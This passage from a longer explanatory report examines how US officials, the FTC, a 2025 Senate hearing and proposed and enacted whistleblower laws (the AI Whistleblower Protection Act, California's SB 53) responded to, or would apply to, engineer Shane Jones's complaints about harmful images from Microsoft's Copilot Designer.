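The only known official response to the January letter was a February 2024 meeting between Jones and staff of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which Senator Cantwell chaired. Senator Murray, Representative Smith and Attorney General Ferguson are not known to have replied publicly, and none of the four officials is known to have announced an investigation. They may have done more, since officials often answer letters privately and investigators often don't disclose their inquiries.

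### Cantwell and the Commerce Committee

Cantwell was the best placed of the three members of Congress to act. Her committee oversees the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and much of federal consumer protection. As chair, she could hold a hearing, ask Microsoft for documents or seek a subpoena for them.

The evidence for the meeting comes from Jones. On March 6 he told O'Brien that he had met with Senate staffers the month before. The same day, in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, he named the committee and offered Microsoft's directors the documents he had given the committee's staff. The meeting very probably happened, because inventing it in a letter to his employer's board would have been reckless.

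Much less is known about the outcome of the meeting. Jones mentioned only staff, so Cantwell may not have attended. He also did not list the documents he gave the committee. If they included the bypass technique or any message about the deleted post, the committee has had better evidence than the public.

Within about a month, Jones got a meeting with staff from the committee best suited to his complaint, a modest step that didn't commit any senator to act. His complaint made headlines but apparently didn't lead to a hearing. Axios observed in March 2024 that whistleblowing "makes headlines and triggers hearings" but had not led to substantial changes in the tech industry.

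### Murray, Smith and Ferguson

Murray and Smith had less direct ways to help. Murray chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, which strongly influences agencies' budgets but does not normally examine product safety. Smith was the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, but his party was in the minority, so he could not call a hearing even on military matters. Either could have written to Microsoft or passed the letter to a colleague. They may have done so, since a referral would not necessarily become public.

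A public letter is probably the easiest way for a senator to press a company. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester and seven other senators sent one to large technology and social media companies about non-consensual, sexualized AI images, according to her office. They asked how the companies removed such images, prevented their distribution and notified victims. The office did not list Murray or Cantwell among the signers. The letter concerned a later wave of images, including ones made by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, but senators could have asked Microsoft similar questions in 2024.

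Ferguson had the most direct legal power over Microsoft. Washington's Consumer Protection Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the attorney general can demand documents from a company before deciding whether to sue. But the January letter provided little basis for an investigation, because it contained no images and did not identify any advertising that might have misled customers. Jones raised the issue of misleading advertising with the FTC five weeks later.

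Ferguson's office had asked the state legislature to create an AI task force before Jones wrote, so his letter could not have prompted the proposal. The legislature approved the task force in 2024 and required a preliminary report by the end of that year, an interim report by December 2025 and a final report by July 2026. The task force's job was to study AI and recommend legislation, not to investigate one company's product.

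Ferguson became governor in January 2025. A year later his successor as attorney general, Nick Brown, joined other attorneys general in a public demand to xAI over sexual images made by Grok. This shows that the office can press an AI company over its product's images even without a law specific to image generators. The case was easier to take up than Jones's because Grok's images were already circulating publicly. In January 2024 Ferguson had one engineer's description of a flaw and news reports about pictures whose origin Microsoft disputed. No public evidence links Brown's demand to Jones's letter.

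### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC confirmed on March 6, 2024 that it had received the letter Jones sent that day, but declined to comment further. Douglas Farrar, the agency's director of public affairs, gave Axios the same answer. The FTC has taken no known public action in response, though its investigations are generally confidential.

Jones had asked the FTC to educate the public about the risks of Copilot Designer, especially parents and teachers who might recommend it for schoolwork. He also hoped the agency would work with companies such as Microsoft to make their disclosures clearer. He had not asked for an investigation, and the FTC could have met his first request with a consumer alert, without deciding whether Microsoft had broken any law.

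But Jones did give the agency the outline of a deception case. A company can break federal consumer protection law by misleading customers about something that matters to their decisions. Jones wrote that Microsoft marketed the product as safe for children of any age while knowing that it added harmful content to harmless requests. He cited its slogan, "Anyone. Anywhere. Any Device", and its "E for Everyone" rating.

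The rating is better evidence than the slogan, because parents use ratings to decide what is suitable for a child. The slogan could mean that Copilot is widely available. The FTC would also have needed to know how often ordinary prompts produced such pictures, which Jones had not measured.

### The committee's hearing in May 2025

On May 8, 2025, fifteen months after the letter, the Commerce Committee questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Republicans controlled the Senate by then, so Ted Cruz of Texas chaired the committee and Cantwell was its senior Democrat.

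Microsoft and OpenAI both testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that Cantwell attended, but her opening statement and first round of questions were about technical standards, energy, chips and exports (*Winning the AI Race*, 2025). In written questions afterwards, she raised deepfakes as a threat to people's ability to tell what is true, and asked each company whether it supported the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Both said they did. Altman described OpenAI's partnership with the institute as focused on national security, so it was an unlikely place to send a complaint about sexualized images.

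Other senators asked about subjects closer to those Jones had written about, though none of the exchanges described here mentioned him or DALL-E 3. John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked how Microsoft tested Copilot before release and whether anyone independent took part. Smith said that OpenAI reviews its model, and then a joint Deployment Safety Board decides whether it is safe to deploy. He added that Microsoft has a second board for its own applications and that red teams attack the features before release.

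Under the joint board, Microsoft and OpenAI shared responsibility for approving a model. When Jones reported a flaw in December 2023, Microsoft treated it as OpenAI's to deal with. Smith did not say whether the board already existed for DALL-E 3. If it did, it would have been an obvious place to send the report. Smith's answer covered decisions made before release, but Jones found the flaw in a product that was already on sale.

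Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked about deepfakes. Altman doubted that anyone could "stop the generation of the content", because people can run openly released models themselves, and he thought limits on mass distribution were more realistic. His argument is good for image generation in general but weaker for DALL-E 3, because OpenAI had not released that model for people to run themselves. OpenAI could therefore withdraw it or change its filters, as Jones had asked.

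Klobuchar also brought up the Take It Down Act, a bill she had worked on with Cruz, which President Trump signed later that month. The law criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It addresses the kind of abuse Taylor Swift suffered in January 2024. But it applies to the people who publish the images and the platforms that host them, while Jones had wanted to hold the makers of the image generators accountable.

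The question closest to Jones's complaint about being silenced came from Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who asked Altman in writing whether companies should encourage employees to raise concerns about threats to national security. Altman replied that OpenAI's employees should feel free to raise issues without fear of reprisal, and that the company had a policy on this for all employees. Such a policy would not have covered Jones, who worked for Microsoft.

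### Protection from retaliation

Jones had asked the government to reassure AI workers that they could raise concerns safely. A week after the hearing, six U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would partly meet this request by prohibiting employers from firing, demoting, threatening, harassing or otherwise discriminating against workers for making certain reports about AI. Its lead sponsor was Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. The others were Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and Democrats Chris Coons, Klobuchar and Schatz. Blackburn, Klobuchar and Schatz sat on the Commerce Committee, but there is no evidence that Jones's meeting with its staff influenced the bill.

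The bill would protect two kinds of report. One is about an "AI security vulnerability", which the bill defines as a security failure that could let someone acquire advanced AI technology, by theft for example. Jones's finding, that some prompts could get prohibited pictures out of a model, would not count.

The other kind is about an "AI violation", which means either a breach of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Jones would have had to rely on the second part. He had called DALL-E 3 a public safety risk and warned about the mental health of children and victims of violence, and he believed neither company had responded properly.

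Jones would not have had to prove any of this, because the bill protects a worker who reasonably believes it. Microsoft's claim that his technique did not work would not settle the matter. It is harder to say whether disturbing pictures are a substantial and specific danger. The law protecting federal employees uses the same phrase, and courts applying it have considered how likely the harm is, how soon it might come and how serious it would be. Jones could name the product and the type of image, but he had little evidence of how many people the images would hurt or how badly. His case would be arguable, but a court could easily rule against him.

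The bill excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. Copilot Designer does not seem to qualify, because its whole purpose is to generate images with AI, though Microsoft might argue that it does.

Whom Jones told would matter as much as what he reported:

| Where Jones took his concerns | Would the bill cover a report there? |
|---|---|
| His managers | Yes |
| Report It Now, Microsoft's incident system | Yes, if he reasonably believed its staff could investigate or act |
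| OpenAI's website | No |
| The LinkedIn letter to OpenAI's board | No |
| Murray, Cantwell and Smith | Yes |
| Commerce Committee staff | Probably, as part of a committee of Congress |
| Ferguson | Probably, as the head of a law enforcement agency |
| The FTC | Yes |
| The committee of Microsoft's board | Probably, because it could order an investigation |

These answers hold only if the danger he reported qualified under the bill. Even then, the bill would have protected the January letter but not the LinkedIn letter, the one communication he says Microsoft made him withdraw. He wrote the January letter partly to complain about having to withdraw it.

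A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Secretary of Labor, then sue in federal court if the Secretary issued no final decision within 180 days. The remedies included reinstatement, double back pay and damages. An employer could not remove these rights by contract. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley's office emphasized the restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements that AI companies had allegedly used. Jones reported no dismissal or lost pay, so most of the remedies would have done little for him, and the main benefit might have been the reassurance he asked for.

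The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on May 15, 2025, the day it was introduced. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu would lead a companion bill in the House. Twenty-two groups later wrote to the committee's chairman in support of the Senate bill. As of June 2026, the bill tracker wtfvote.us listed the referral as the latest action. Unless Congress passes the bill before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

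California has gone further, but for a narrower group. The whistleblower provisions of its SB 53, in force since January 2026, protect employees of companies that develop the models requiring the most computing power, and only if their work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Jones tested DALL-E 3 in his spare time, so he would probably not qualify. He also appears to have worked in Washington State, where a California employment law would be unlikely to help him.

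The larger obstacle is the subject of his report. SB 53 protects both warnings about dangers from catastrophic risk and reports that a developer has broken the act. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and it must also involve something like help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Sexualized women in pictures of car accidents fall far short of that definition, so SB 53 would give little protection to an engineer with the same complaint today, even in California.

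### A system for reporting and tracking

Jones also asked for a government system to report and track specific AI risks. SB 53 created something similar for the most serious cases. It requires California's Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. Developers generally must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines an incident in terms of deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and loss of control, so a report like Jones's would fall outside this system too.

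SB 53 also addresses Jones's complaint that he could not find out what had happened to his reports at Microsoft. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send them monthly updates on any investigation. This is close to what Jones wanted from his employer, but again it applies only to catastrophic risks and violations of the act.

In written answers after the 2025 hearing, Smith told the Senate Commerce Committee that Microsoft worked with government agencies to set up clear procedures for reporting and correcting AI errors, which is more than Jones said he found as an employee. For other users, Smith mentioned channels for reporting abuse but did not say whether people who used them would learn the outcome.

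The FTC's ordinary complaint system is probably the nearest federal equivalent for harmful images from a consumer product. Anyone can use it, and the agency looks for patterns across complaints but does not resolve individual ones. An engineer who reported a flaw there might not find out whether anyone had tested it.
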